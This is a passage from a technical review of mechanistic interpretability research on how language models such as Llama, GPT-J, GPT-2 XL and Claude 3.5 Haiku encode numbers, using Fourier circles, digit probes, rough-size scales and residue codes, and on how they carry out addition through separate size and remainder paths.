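A probe that put the entire number on one circle was right less than 1% of the time, partly because neighbours on a circle for 2,000 numbers are only 0.18 degrees apart. This shows that the model does not place numbers that precisely on a large circle, but it could still store their rough size.

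The models' mistakes also suggest that they represent numbers by their digits. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. When it compared two numbers that differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171, it got 6% wrong if the units digit differed, 3% if the tens digit did and 8% if the hundreds digit did. A model that relied on rough size should make the most errors when only the units digit differs.

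Zhu and colleagues found something similar in Mistral-7B, although they emphasize a linear scale. They asked the model for 5678 + 1234 and replaced the vector at one digit of 5678 with the vector at the same position from a run with 9999. At layer 8, replacing the vector at the 7 gave 6932, which is 5698 + 1234. The model added as if only that digit had changed, even though the vector there also contains the value of the digits before it.

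A digit probe can succeed even if the model has no separate circle for each digit place. Suppose the vector contains a smooth circle of period 100, on which each number is 3.6 degrees from the next. The ten numbers from 30 to 39 then cover an arc of 32.4 degrees. A probe for the tens digit can rotate the circle so that this arc is centred on 108 degrees, the target for 3. Every number in the arc is then within 16.2 degrees of the target, and the boundaries between digits are 18 degrees from it, so the nearest digit is always the right one.

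A probe for the tens digit would succeed even if the model stored all ten numbers that share that digit at exactly the same point. If the model instead spaces 100 numbers evenly around a smooth circle, the numbers at the ends of each ten-number arc are only 1.8 degrees from the boundary with a neighbouring digit. Reading the digit then takes more precision, but waves with shorter periods can help there. Digit circles and the helix may therefore be two accounts of the same structure.

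In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues built a probe that uses waves directly. They studied the token embeddings of 0 to 999 in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model has only one embedding for 42, so an ordinary classifier trained without it cannot learn to recognize 42.

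Their probe avoids this problem by using a fixed table that describes each of the 1,000 numbers by the values of a set of sine and cosine waves. The probe learns to match embeddings to rows of the table from 95% of the numbers, then must find the right row for the other 5%. It did this almost perfectly in every model except OLMo 2 32B, and better than a linear probe, a logarithmic probe or one with a table of binary digits. On random vectors, and on embeddings with shuffled labels, it never found the right row.

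OLMo 2 32B, the exception, got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, although its embeddings showed little of the wave pattern. A model can therefore do accurate arithmetic without clear waves in its token embeddings, perhaps because it forms the waves in later layers.

In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread the numbers 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted their embeddings until the probe read them correctly. Errors on additions involving the four numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and errors on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. The researchers call the scale of this experiment anecdotal, but the result is some evidence that the wave pattern helps the model calculate.

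In October 2025, Štefánik and colleagues extended the work from embeddings to hidden vectors and from isolated numbers to ordinary text, with passages about times, arithmetic, medicine and cooking. Their sine-wave probes were more accurate than the linear, logarithmic and other probes from earlier work. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did much worse on ordinary text. Most of the other studies in this section used artificial prompts, so their probes may not carry over to ordinary text either.

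A probe trained on one layer of the 1B model also worked on most other layers. It did not work on the first and last layers, because information about the number is spread over many more features there. The wave pattern seems to change little through the middle of the model. The researchers attribute this mainly to the residual stream, so high probe accuracy at layer 10 does not show that layer 10 does anything with the waves.

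### Why a small part of the vector can hold the exact digit

In these studies, PCA and distance measurements show which differences between vectors are large, while a trained probe shows whether some combination of a vector's entries predicts a property, however small those entries are.

Suppose a vector has three entries. The first is n/100, so it runs from 0 to about 10 as n goes from 0 to 999. The other two place the last digit on a circle of radius 0.5. The first entry has a variance of about 8.3 and the other two have a combined variance of 0.25, so size accounts for 97% of the variation. PCA would return size as its first component, and a study of distances would find that size explains nearly everything. A test like Cacioli's, which requires a poor fit first, would not be run.

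Suppose each entry also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Successive numbers are only 0.01 apart in the first entry, so the noise blurs n by about five in either direction. Neighbouring digits on the circle are 0.31 apart, so a probe that reads only the circle's two entries gets the last digit wrong about once in 500 times. The exact digit is in the 3% of the variation that PCA would treat as a detail, while the other 97% gives only a rough size.

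Probe results also depend on how precise a prediction must be. Zhu and colleagues counted predictions within 1% as accurate, and correlation is an even looser measure. Kadlčík and colleagues accepted only the exact integer, which a linear probe would have to predict to within half a unit across a range of 1,000. Their result shows that size along a line is not precise enough to identify a number, as Zhu and colleagues had already found, although Kadlčík and colleagues say it contradicts the finding that models encode numbers linearly.

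Trained probes have the opposite weakness, as they can read information that the model ignores, so interventions are a better check. Levy and Geva's digit edits produced exactly the intended number in at most 15% of cases and came at least close to it in 47% to 50%. Moving the vector along a linear size direction to a specific number succeeded in less than 1% of cases. This favours the circles for exact values, but the linear intervention might have done better if Levy and Geva had aimed only for roughly the right size.

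Fu and colleagues proved that a Fourier spike can occur without a readable last digit, and they found such cases in LSTMs, an older type of neural network.

### Linear or logarithmic

These explanations remove most of the conflict between size and digits. It is harder to tell whether models represent size on a linear or a logarithmic scale, partly because the answer can depend on the range of numbers tested. Between 500 and 999, the logarithm is almost a straight line, and its correlation with the number itself is 0.996. From 1 to 1,000, the correlation is 0.87. A straight line can therefore fit well in a study of a narrow range even if the model uses a logarithm.

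By contrast, ten of the 26 numbers in Cacioli's sample are 10 or below, where the two curves differ most, so his result depends heavily on how far apart the model places small numbers. As he acknowledges, his method also cannot distinguish a logarithm from other smooth curves that flatten as numbers grow. The ratings that Marjieh and colleagues collected cover every number from 0 to 999 equally and still favour the logarithm, but they record the models' answers rather than the distances between vectors.

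Marjieh and colleagues suggest that the scale may depend on context, being linear in arithmetic and logarithmic elsewhere. They cite a study by Zhu and colleagues as evidence for the linear scale, but its probe predicted a logarithm. The study therefore does not support their idea, though the idea may still be right.

Another possibility is that the largest differences between vectors follow a logarithm, while a probe can reconstruct an evenly spaced scale from weaker directions, such as slow waves. This would explain why PCA gives a β near 1 while PLS usually gives a higher one in the same model. It would also fit the success of the helix, whose sine of period 100 can capture some of the curvature that a straight line misses.

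The studies that compare a line with a logarithm all leave out the circles, and the helix includes the circles but uses a straight line. A fairer test would add the same circles to both a line and a logarithm, then use all the numbers from 0 to 999 to check which version better predicts the vectors of numbers left out of the fit. This would also cover the large numbers missing from the earlier samples, where a line and a logarithm look most alike.

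## How rough size and exact remainders together identify a number

Whether a model stores size on a linear or a logarithmic scale, it might also need remainders. As the sum 15 + 93 showed, neither rough size nor remainders are enough alone to identify 108. How much the remainders help can be calculated. Models may have learned both parts because of this advantage, but that is a conjecture, and experiments give it mixed support.

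### Numbers that share every remainder

A number's parity and its remainder after division by 5 determine its last digit. For example, 108 is even and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and 8 is the only digit that fits both conditions. Longer periods also determine the tens digit. The six periods that Feucht and colleagues recovered from Llama-3.1-8B all divide 100, so together they determine only the last two digits. The numbers 8, 108, 208 and so on up to 908 therefore sit at the same point on the circle for each period.

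These ten numbers are spaced 100 apart, so a rough size is enough to distinguish them if its error is below 50. Without a usable size, a model could easily confuse them. This may be why Llama sometimes answered 114 instead of 14 when Feucht and colleagues patched a sum from a question about months into an addition prompt.

Other remainders could also separate 8 from 108. Fu and colleagues trained linear probes on the token embeddings of several pretrained models. The remainder after division by 3 is 2 for 8 and 0 for 108, and a probe recovered this remainder almost perfectly in Llama-3-8B. In DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, probes for the remainders after division by 5, 7, 8 and 9 all had a κ of at least 84%. No two numbers below 2,520 share all four of these remainders, so a large model could in principle identify every number from 0 to 999 without using size, though the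 probes do not show that DeepSeek-V3 does this.

If a number line places 108 at exactly 108, that position already determines its parity, its last digit and everything else about it. Remainders are therefore useful only if the model represents size imprecisely, or if later layers cannot read it precisely.

### A blurred number line

Suppose a model stores each number as a position on a line, with normally distributed error of standard deviation 2. It stores 108 at 105.3, which rounds to 105. If the model also stores that the number is even, the nearest candidate is 106, which is still wrong. If it instead stores that the remainder after division by 5 is 3, the closest candidates are 103 and 108, and 103 is slightly closer. If it stores that the last digit is 8, the candidates are 98, 108 and 118, and the nearest is 108.

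Numbers that share the same remainder after division by T are T apart. Choosing the one nearest the rough estimate is correct whenever the estimate's error is smaller than T/2.

| Information besides the blurred size | Gap between candidates | Error must be below | Chance of the exact number |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.5 | 20% |
| parity | 2 | 1 | 38% |
| remainder after division by 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 79% |
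| last digit | 10 | 5 | 99% |

The percentages are calculated from the normal distribution and assume that the remainder is always right. If a model got the last digit wrong 5% of the time, the percentage in the last row would fall to about 94%.

The example also suggests that longer periods help with larger numbers. Several studies found that the distances between number vectors grow with the logarithm of the number, which would make the blur larger for larger numbers. Suppose the standard deviation is 2% of the number. At 100 it is 2, and adding the last digit gives the exact number 99% of the time. At 500 it is 10, and the same method works only 38% of the time, while adding the last two digits would almost always work.

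The noise in this example stands for error that is not random in a real model, where the token embedding of 108 is the same every time. The error varies with how far each number lies from its ideal place on the line and how much other information in the same vector disturbs the reading.

### Adding along GPT-J's line

Kantamneni and Tegmark estimated how accurate GPT-J would be if it added with its linear representation alone. They took the vectors for the numbers 0 to 99 after layer 0, kept the first 50 principal components and fitted a line ℓ, which gives each number a position. The fit had an R² of 0.997. They then added the positions of two numbers and counted the result as correct if the closest number on the line was the true sum.

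On problems with answers below 100, this method got less than 20% right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. The line's R² was 0.997, but an exact answer requires an error of less than half a unit. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a variance of 833, so the 0.3% that the line misses is a variance of 2.5, or a typical error of 1.6 in each position. Adding two positions combines their errors into a standard deviation of about 2.2, so rounding would be right about 18% of the time.

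The test probably makes the line look more accurate than it is, because a fit with 50 directions can match 100 numbers closely by chance. On the other hand, it compares a calculation on the vectors after layer 0 with the output of the whole model, whose other 27 layers might make a rough size more precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark don't report a comparable score for addition using only the circles, so the test shows that the line is imprecise but not how much the circles help.

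They call these results preliminary and conjecture that GPT-J uses circles as "a built-in redundancy to avoid errors", much as people add with decimal digits rather than a slide rule. A slide rule works with lengths, so its accuracy depends on how finely someone can read the scale. Digits avoid this problem because people can still recognize an 8 that is slightly smudged.

### Small circles beside a large one

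A circle of period 100 gives each number from 0 to 99 its own point, so the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 seem unnecessary. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a May 2026 blog post about work by Feucht and colleagues, calls the reason for having them "something of an open question". It suggests that large circles are imprecise, so parity helps to distinguish 17 from 16 and 18.

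Geometry makes this plausible. On a circle of radius 1 with period T, consecutive whole numbers are 2·sin(π/T) apart, which is 2.00 for T = 2, 1.18 for T = 5, 0.62 for T = 10 and only 0.06 for T = 100. The table compares 108 with five other numbers on these circles. The last column combines the four distances by Pythagoras' theorem, as if the circles lay in mutually perpendicular planes.

| Compared with 108 | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | All four circles |
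|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 2.00 | 1.18 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 2.40 |
| 106 | 0 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.13 | 2.24 |
| 103 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.31 | 2.85 |
| 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The small circles increase the distance between 107 and 108 from 0.06 to 2.40. The numbers most easily confused with 108 are then 98 and 118, which differ from it by 10, and numbers that differ from it by a multiple of 100, which only size can distinguish from it.

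GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. When it gave a wrong number for a sum, the number was off by exactly 10 in about 74% of cases, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark. Levy and Geva found errors in Llama 3 8B that look similar. A precise last digit and a less precise tens digit would produce such errors, although other faults could too.

Circles in real models vary in radius. In GPT-J the radius grows with the period, which offsets some of the crowding on the period-100 circle. That circle would need a radius about ten times that of the period-10 circle for its neighbouring numbers to be equally far apart.

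Feucht and colleagues provide more direct evidence for the role of parity. They found two neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that respond to parity. One fires for the sum of an even and an odd number, and the other for the sum of two even numbers. When the outputs of both neurons were set to zero on questions about months, the model shifted probability from the correct answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. Its answers remained approximately right but became less precise, as the argument about noise predicts.

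However, the argument does not explain all errors. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested whether sharper circles would make Llama-3.1-8B more accurate. They asked it questions such as "What month is four months after June?", which requires adding 4 to 6 because June is month 6. The sums went up to 96. The model got 36.3% right. Fine-tuning on the correct answers raised this to 71.9% and tightened the clusters on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. A version trained only to move its vectors towards ideal circles, with no feedback on its answers, got 73.3% right.

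They then copied only the sharpened circles from the fine-tuned models into the original model at layer 18. Accuracy barely changed, at 37.3%, and copying the same number of random directions did no better. Copying the 16 directions that differed most between the models recovered most of the improvement from fine-tuning. Training towards sharper circles therefore improved accuracy, but mainly through changes outside those circles.

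One likely reason is that many errors on this task occur after the addition. Feucht and colleagues took vectors from month questions that Llama had answered wrongly and patched them into addition prompts, and the model produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert a number such as 30 into June. A blurred sum cannot explain those mistakes, so this task is a weak test of the conjecture.

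### Residue number systems and grid cells

Computer engineers also store numbers as remainders. *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025) describes a residue number system as a list of remainders for moduli that have no common factor. With the moduli 7, 11 and 13, every number from 0 to 1,000 has a different list, because 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001.

For example, with the moduli 7, 11 and 13, the number 15 becomes (1, 4, 2) and 93 becomes (2, 5, 2). Adding the matching remainders gives (3, 9, 4), the code for 108. Nothing carries over from one addition to another, so all three can run at the same time. If a sum reaches its modulus, the system subtracts the modulus.

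The drawback is that a number's size is hard to see from its remainders. The number 500 becomes (3, 5, 6), which doesn't show at a glance that 500 is larger than 108. *Residue Number System Comparison revisited, a software perspective* (2026) covers the special methods needed to compare two such numbers. A model that also stores rough size can compare most pairs without these methods.

Goodfire describes the circles as a variant of a residue number system whose moduli may share factors. The circles' moduli, 2, 5, 10 and 100, distinguish only 100 numbers, while four moduli of similar size without common factors could distinguish thousands. Because of the shared factors, the circles repeat some information. The period-100 circle already gives the last digit, but the smaller circles give it in a form that is easier to read.

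Repeated information can correct errors, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that researchers look in language models for error-correcting codes like those of grid cells. Grid cells are neurons in the mammalian brain that fire at regular intervals as an animal moves. Different groups of grid cells have different spacings, and each group indicates the animal's position only up to a multiple of its spacing, just as a remainder identifies a number only up to a multiple of the divisor.

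A model of this code appears in work by Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*. It stores a number x as a phase φ for each spacing λ, which is the fraction of a cycle left over after dividing x by λ. To recover the number, a decoder computes a score for every candidate x and picks the highest:

score(x) = Σ cos[2π(x/λ − φ)]

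The decoder scores each candidate number by adding up one cosine for each spacing. At the stored number, every cosine is 1. At other numbers, the cosines usually differ and partly cancel. If the spacings are 2, 5, 10 and 100 and the stored number is 108, then 108 scores 4, 107 scores 1.12 and 98 scores 3.81. The number 8 also scores 4, so the decoder needs a rough size to tell 8 from 108.

The simplest way to reduce noise is to average many copies of the same value, but N copies reduce the noise only by a factor of √N. In the blurred-line example, it would take 100 copies of the size to match the accuracy of one copy plus the last digit. Zlokapa and colleagues show that a grid code does much better, because the number of spacings it needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable chance of an error.

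That result assumes many spacings with no common factors, but language models have a few periods that mostly divide one another. The guarantee therefore does not apply to the models, though the comparison explains why several periods can protect a number from noise.

### When size hides the remainder

So far the argument has treated size and remainders as separate pieces of information. They can also interfere if a vector stores both along the same direction, as in the one-column embedding from Fu and colleagues' proof:

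e(n) = A·(n mod 10) + B·⌊n/10⌋

For the numbers 0 to 999 with A = 1, numbers with different last digits fall in separate ranges of e(n) when B = 0.01. When B = 10, e(n) equals n, so numbers with different last digits interleave.

The Fourier power at period 10 and its harmonics is 8,250 in both cases. Fu and colleagues prove that this power, which they write Φ_T for period T, depends only on the averages of the classes. If S_B is the matrix that describes how the class averages spread out, then

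Tr(S_B) = Φ_T / N

Tr(S_B) is the variance of the class averages, summed over all directions. It is 8.25 for both values of B, because changing B moves all ten averages by the same amount. The variance within each class does change, from 0.083 for B = 0.01 to about 83,000 for B = 10. The Fisher ratio, a standard measure of how well a linear probe can separate classes, is the variance between classes divided by the variance within them. It is 99 for B = 0.01 and about 0.0001 for B = 10.

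This also clarifies one half of their theorem, that a probe cannot beat chance if Φ_T is zero. That half applies only to probes that rely on differences between class averages. Suppose the numbers 0 to 3 have the embeddings −1, 0, 1 and 0. The even and odd numbers both average 0, so there is no power at period 2. But a rule that calls values above 0.5 even and the rest odd gets three of the four right. Logistic regression, which Fu and colleagues use for their probes, would not learn this rule, because when the class averages are equal, its loss is lowest with all weights at zero.

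Real embeddings have many directions, and a probe can choose the one with the highest Fisher ratio. If S_W describes the spread within classes, the best ratio is λ_max(S_W⁻¹S_B), the largest eigenvalue of that product. Fu and colleagues show that

Φ_T / [N·(T − 1)·λ_max(S_W)] ≤ λ_max(S_W⁻¹S_B) ≤ Φ_T / [N·λ_min(S_W)]

where λ_max(S_W) and λ_min(S_W) are the variances within classes in the directions where they vary most and least. More Fourier power raises both limits. The gap between them depends on how uneven the variation is. The upper limit is T − 1 times the condition number of S_W larger than the lower one, and the condition number is λ_max(S_W)/λ_min(S_W).

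Fu and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in practice. They trained a Transformer and an LSTM, each with roughly 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Both sets of embeddings had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, and the LSTM had more power at period 10 than the Transformer. But a linear probe for the last digit reached a κ of 85% (86.5% accuracy) on the Transformer and only chance on the LSTM. The LSTM's best Fisher ratio was about a hundred times smaller than the Transformer's.

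Even the frequencies of number tokens in the training text, with no model involved, showed the same spikes and failed the same test. Which aspects of training make the last digit readable is a separate question.

Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the LSTM's condition number, which was 8,569 for the last digit. The bound makes such a failure possible, but a high condition number does not cause one by itself. The earlier example vector, with size in one entry and the last digit on a small circle in two others, has a condition number of about 3,300, yet a probe that reads only the circle is almost always right. Failure depends on whether the directions that carry the remainder also carry a lot of other variation. In GPT-J, size should interfere little with the small circles, because the line that represents size is nearly at right angles to them.

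## Addition by a rough path and an exact path

To add 15 and 93, a model has to use the sizes and remainders of both numbers to find the size and remainders of their sum. In June 2024, Zhou and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 XL does this along two paths. One estimates how large the answer is, and the other computes its remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Researchers have since found a similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in single neurons of Llama models, but they disagree about how many paths there are and whether the paths form a single method.

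### From a rough guess to 108

Zhou and colleagues took the already trained GPT-2 XL and fine-tuned it on sums of two numbers from 0 to 260. Every answer is at most 520, so the model can give it as one token. They phrased the sums in five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93" and "Total of 15 and 93". The model correctly answered 99.74% of the 3,420 questions held out of training. The whole dataset has about 34,200 questions, close to the 34,191 different pairs that the numbers from 0 to 260 form if order doesn't matter. The test questions therefore probably used pairs that were new to the model, so memorized answers would not explain its accuracy.

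The researchers then applied the logit lens after each of the model's 48 layers and found that the prediction approached the answer gradually. Between layers 20 and 30 it was rarely correct but often within 10 of the right number, and later layers refined it. If the model had looked up the answer, one layer should have switched the prediction to the right number, as happens when a model maps a country to its capital.

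Applying the unembedding matrix to each layer's attention and MLP output separately shows where the refinement comes from. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raises the logits of all even numbers. The logits from the attention output in layer 40 have their strongest waves at periods 5 and 10, which peak at numbers that leave the same remainders as 108 when divided by 5 and 10. Most MLP layers also give higher logits to numbers near 108, which Zhou and colleagues call approximation, while nearly all attention layers produce repeating patterns, which they call classification.

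The same division appears in the average over all the test questions. In the last 15 layers, both kinds of output have spikes near periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, but only the MLPs also have strong waves with long periods. For 15 + 93, the five strongest waves in the final logits are enough to put the peak at 108.

A slow wave can contribute to this peak without being accurate. Suppose a wave of period 520 should peak at 108 but peaks at 112. Its value at 108 is only 0.1% below its maximum, so waves of period 2, 5 and 10 can still separate 108 from its neighbours. However, the slow wave barely separates 108 from 98 and 118. Even if it peaks at exactly 108, its value there is only 0.7% higher than at 98. The model therefore needs either a very strong slow wave or additional waves with intermediate periods to get the tens digit right.

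### Removing waves from a layer's output

These patterns show what the layers write, but not whether the model needs it. To test that, Zhou and colleagues removed either the long or the short periods from the layers' outputs and measured how many answers the model still got right. The waves run over the logits of the numbers 0 to 520, while a layer's output is a hidden vector, so the filter has to change the vector in a way that removes the chosen waves from the logits. For an output x, it finds the vector y that solves

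minimize ‖y − x‖² subject to B·F·W^U·y = 0

Here W^U turns the vector into logits, F turns the logits into waves, and B is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every wave to remove and a 0 for every wave to keep. The result, y = N·Nᵀ·x, is the vector closest to x that contributes nothing at the unwanted periods. The columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the solutions of the constraint. The filter is thus a projection that removes only the part of x that would produce the unwanted waves.

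Zhou and colleagues applied the filter to the attention outputs, the MLP outputs or both, with the cutoff at a period of 10.4.

| Filtered outputs | Periods removed | Accuracy | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 99.74% | 0.0073 |
| attention | long | 99.12% | 0.0352 |
| MLP | long | 35.89% | 2.1399 |
| attention and MLP | long | 5.94% | 4.0842 |
| attention | short | 78.36% | 0.5943 |
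| MLP | short | 98.10% | 0.1213 |
| attention and MLP | short | 27.08% | 1.8598 |

The model depends on long periods mainly in the MLP outputs and on short periods mainly in the attention outputs. (One sentence in the paper swaps "high frequency" and "low frequency", but the table and the rest of the text agree.) The number of waves removed does not explain the difference, because in the MLP outputs, removing the 49 waves with periods above the cutoff does far more damage than removing the 211 below it.

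The roles of attention and the MLPs overlap, though. Removing short periods lowers accuracy by 21.4 percentage points when only attention is filtered and by 1.6 when only the MLPs are, but by 72.7 when both are. If only attention supplied the remainders, filtering the MLPs as well should have made little difference, so each kind of layer can evidently make up for part of what the other has lost. Zhou and colleagues accept this for short periods, but say that the MLPs alone do most of the approximation. Yet removing long periods from both lowers accuracy by 93.8 points, well above the 0.6 for attention alone and 63.9 for the MLPs alone, so attention must carry some information about size.

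Like the logit lens, the filter misses information that only later layers use, because it deletes only what W^U would turn into logits. The table therefore shows more about what the layers contribute to the output than about the intermediate steps.

The model's errors fit these two roles. When the researchers removed long periods from the MLPs, its wrong answers were off by multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 and 100, so the last digit was still right. When they removed short periods from attention, its wrong answers were always off by less than 6, so the size was still approximately right.

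Zhou and colleagues found the same patterns when they wrote the sums with the plus sign after both numbers. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to multiply, with products up to 10,000. It learned this less well than addition, with 74.58% accuracy on validation questions, but its logits had spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10.

### Errors in models without fine-tuning

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) object in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that training on sums may have changed how the model adds. The objection is fair for the filter results, which come from the fine-tuned model. It is weaker for the spikes, because a copy of GPT-2 XL that learned the same sums from random starting weights did not develop them.

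Zhou and colleagues also tested two models without fine-tuning, GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters. They put four solved examples in each prompt, because the models could not do the task without them. In both models, the layers' outputs had spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. When the models got a sum wrong, the error was a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases for GPT-J and 73% for Phi-2. Kantamneni and Tegmark reported 74% for GPT-J, but they counted only errors of exactly 10 and used smaller numbers.

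With closed models, the researchers could examine only the answers. With no examples in the prompt, all the wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were off by a multiple of 10, as were 87% of those from Google's PaLM-2. If errors were spread evenly, only about 10% would be. These models evidently get the last digit right more reliably than the rest of the number.

That is much weaker evidence that the closed models use Fourier features. A person who adds on paper and forgets to carry a 1 is also off by 10 or 100. The models also do well on such sums, so the percentages may rest on few mistakes.

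### Two paths for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two paths to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the sum, and the other computes its last digit, 5. Together they give the exact answer, 95, as long as the estimate is off by less than five.

The method comes from a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), *Circuit Tracing*. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLPs using a large set of units called features, of which only a few are active at a time. They replace the MLPs with this network to get a replacement model that is easier to interpret. For a given prompt,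 they calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to other features and to the output, and draw the result as an attribution graph.

Such a graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the real model. The researchers test such hypotheses by perturbing the mechanism in question and checking whether the output changes as expected from the graph.

Some features on the exact path work like entries in a table of digit sums. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, one feature is active when the inputs end in 6 and 9, and it makes answers that end in 5 more likely. A complete table would need only 55 entries if the order of the two digits does not matter.

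The logits alone cannot show whether a model computes the last digit with waves like those in GPT-2 XL or looks it up in a table, because the two would look alike there. A feature that raises the logit of every number ending in 5 has power at period 10 and its four harmonics. Zhou and colleagues found spikes at four of these five periods for addition and at all five for multiplication.

The transcoder only approximates the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that such learned features leave errors that nobody can interpret, and that a single concept may be split over several features. Outsiders also can't repeat the experiment, because Claude's weights are not public. Evidence from the neurons of open models is therefore an important check.

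### Neurons for ranges and remainders

Nikankin and colleagues examined such neurons in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without fine-tuning any of the models. Their prompts have four tokens, as in "226 − 68 =", and cover all four basic operations. They used only prompts that the model answers correctly.

They first located the parts of the model that matter by patching in activations from another, randomly chosen prompt. In Llama 3 8B, few attention heads had a large effect, and each of those copied information from one earlier position to the equals sign. The MLPs from layer 16 onwards then produced the answer, which a linear probe could read from about that layer. This differs from GPT-2 XL, where attention supplied most of the remainders.

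To measure how much of the model's behaviour these parts explain, the researchers replaced the output of every other part with its average over all arithmetic prompts. They call the resulting score faithfulness:

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit. Nikankin and colleagues measure it for the selected parts c, for the whole model M, and for a model with every part replaced, ∅. The selected parts scored 0.96 on average over the four operations, which they take to mean that these parts account for 96% of the model's performance. That interpretation is somewhat generous, because if the correct answer has 96% of the highest logit, another answer still ranks above it.

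An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, leaving aside constant terms:

MLP output = Σ h_n·v_n

The number h_n is the activity of neuron n on the current prompt, and v_n is a fixed vector that the neuron adds in proportion to h_n. Each neuron is highly active on certain prompts, and its v_n raises the logits of certain answers. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep faithfulness high.

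Many of these neurons follow rules that a person can recognize. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 is highly active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of those results. Other neurons respond to a remainder, for example when the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues listed such rules by inspecting the neurons, then used a program to assign a neuron to a rule if at least 60% of the prompts overlapped. The program classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

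A few neurons together can determine an answer that none of them determines alone. Suppose that on 226 − 68 one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another raises those from 140 to 165, and a third raises those that end in 8. Only 158 gets a higher score from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple, independent rules whose contributions add up.

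To test the idea, they switched off all the neurons for one rule by setting them to zero. Accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by 29 points on average, from 95%, and fell less on other prompts. The model still answered most questions correctly, partly because other rules also supported the right answer. When they instead switched off neurons from all the rules that fit a particular prompt, accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons from rules that did not fit.

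The researchers defined the rules by eye, and acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model. All four models also have single tokens for multi-digit numbers, so models with different tokenizers might use different mechanisms.

### Last digits, tens digits and other remainders

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues searched for neurons more systematically. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the output on each sum. The estimate multiplies the neuron's activity by a gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that neuron in a simplified version of the model.

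They then chose a property, such as a sum that ends in 7, and scored each neuron by AUROC, the probability that the neuron contributes more on a random sum with the property than on a random sum without it. A value of 0.5 is chance, and values near 1 or 0 mean that the neuron separates the two groups almost perfectly.

For each possible last digit of the sum, at least one neuron had an AUROC above 0.9. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 reached 0.999, and the best for sums ending in 7 reached 0.997. On a chart with the two added numbers as axes, the sums to which such a neuron contributes form diagonal stripes ten steps apart.

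Neurons that track other remainders were much rarer. For division by 2 to 9, Arora and colleagues found essentially two, one for parity and one in the final layer that responds to whether the sum is divisible by 5. For divisors that share no factor with 10, such as 3 and 7, all neurons stayed close to chance. This agrees with the spikes at 2, 5 and 10. It also serves as a control, because a search that turned up patterns by accident should have found some for 3 and 7 as well.

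The neurons for the tens digit were less clear. Arora and colleagues suggest that these may track the approximate size of the sum instead of computing the tens digit. The two could be confused when the tens digit is 1. The sums run up to 198, so that digit covers both 10 to 19 and 110 to 119. Of the 10,000 questions, 155 have a sum in the lower range and 845 in the upper one. A neuron that responded only to sums from 110 to 119 would therefore score 0.92 as a detector of that tens digit. The best neuron they found for it scored 0.891, so it could just be responding to a range of sums.

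The same explanation fails for a tens digit of 4. Sums from 40 to 49 account for 455 questions and sums from 140 to 149 for 545, so a neuron that responded only in the upper range would score 0.77. The best neuron scored 0.965, so it must respond in both ranges. Its response repeats every 100 numbers, like a tens digit and unlike a rough size. Llama thus seems to have some neurons that follow the sum's rough size and others whose response repeats every 100.

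### A separate circuit for each digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue that language models calculate the units, tens and hundreds of a sum with three separate groups of neurons. To find these groups, they used 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers without carrying and scored each neuron by how well its activity distinguished the digit pairs in one place. For instance, 157 + 431 and 767 + 211 both add 7 and 1 in the units place. A neuron that is similarly active on all such sums, and differently on others, would belong to the units group.

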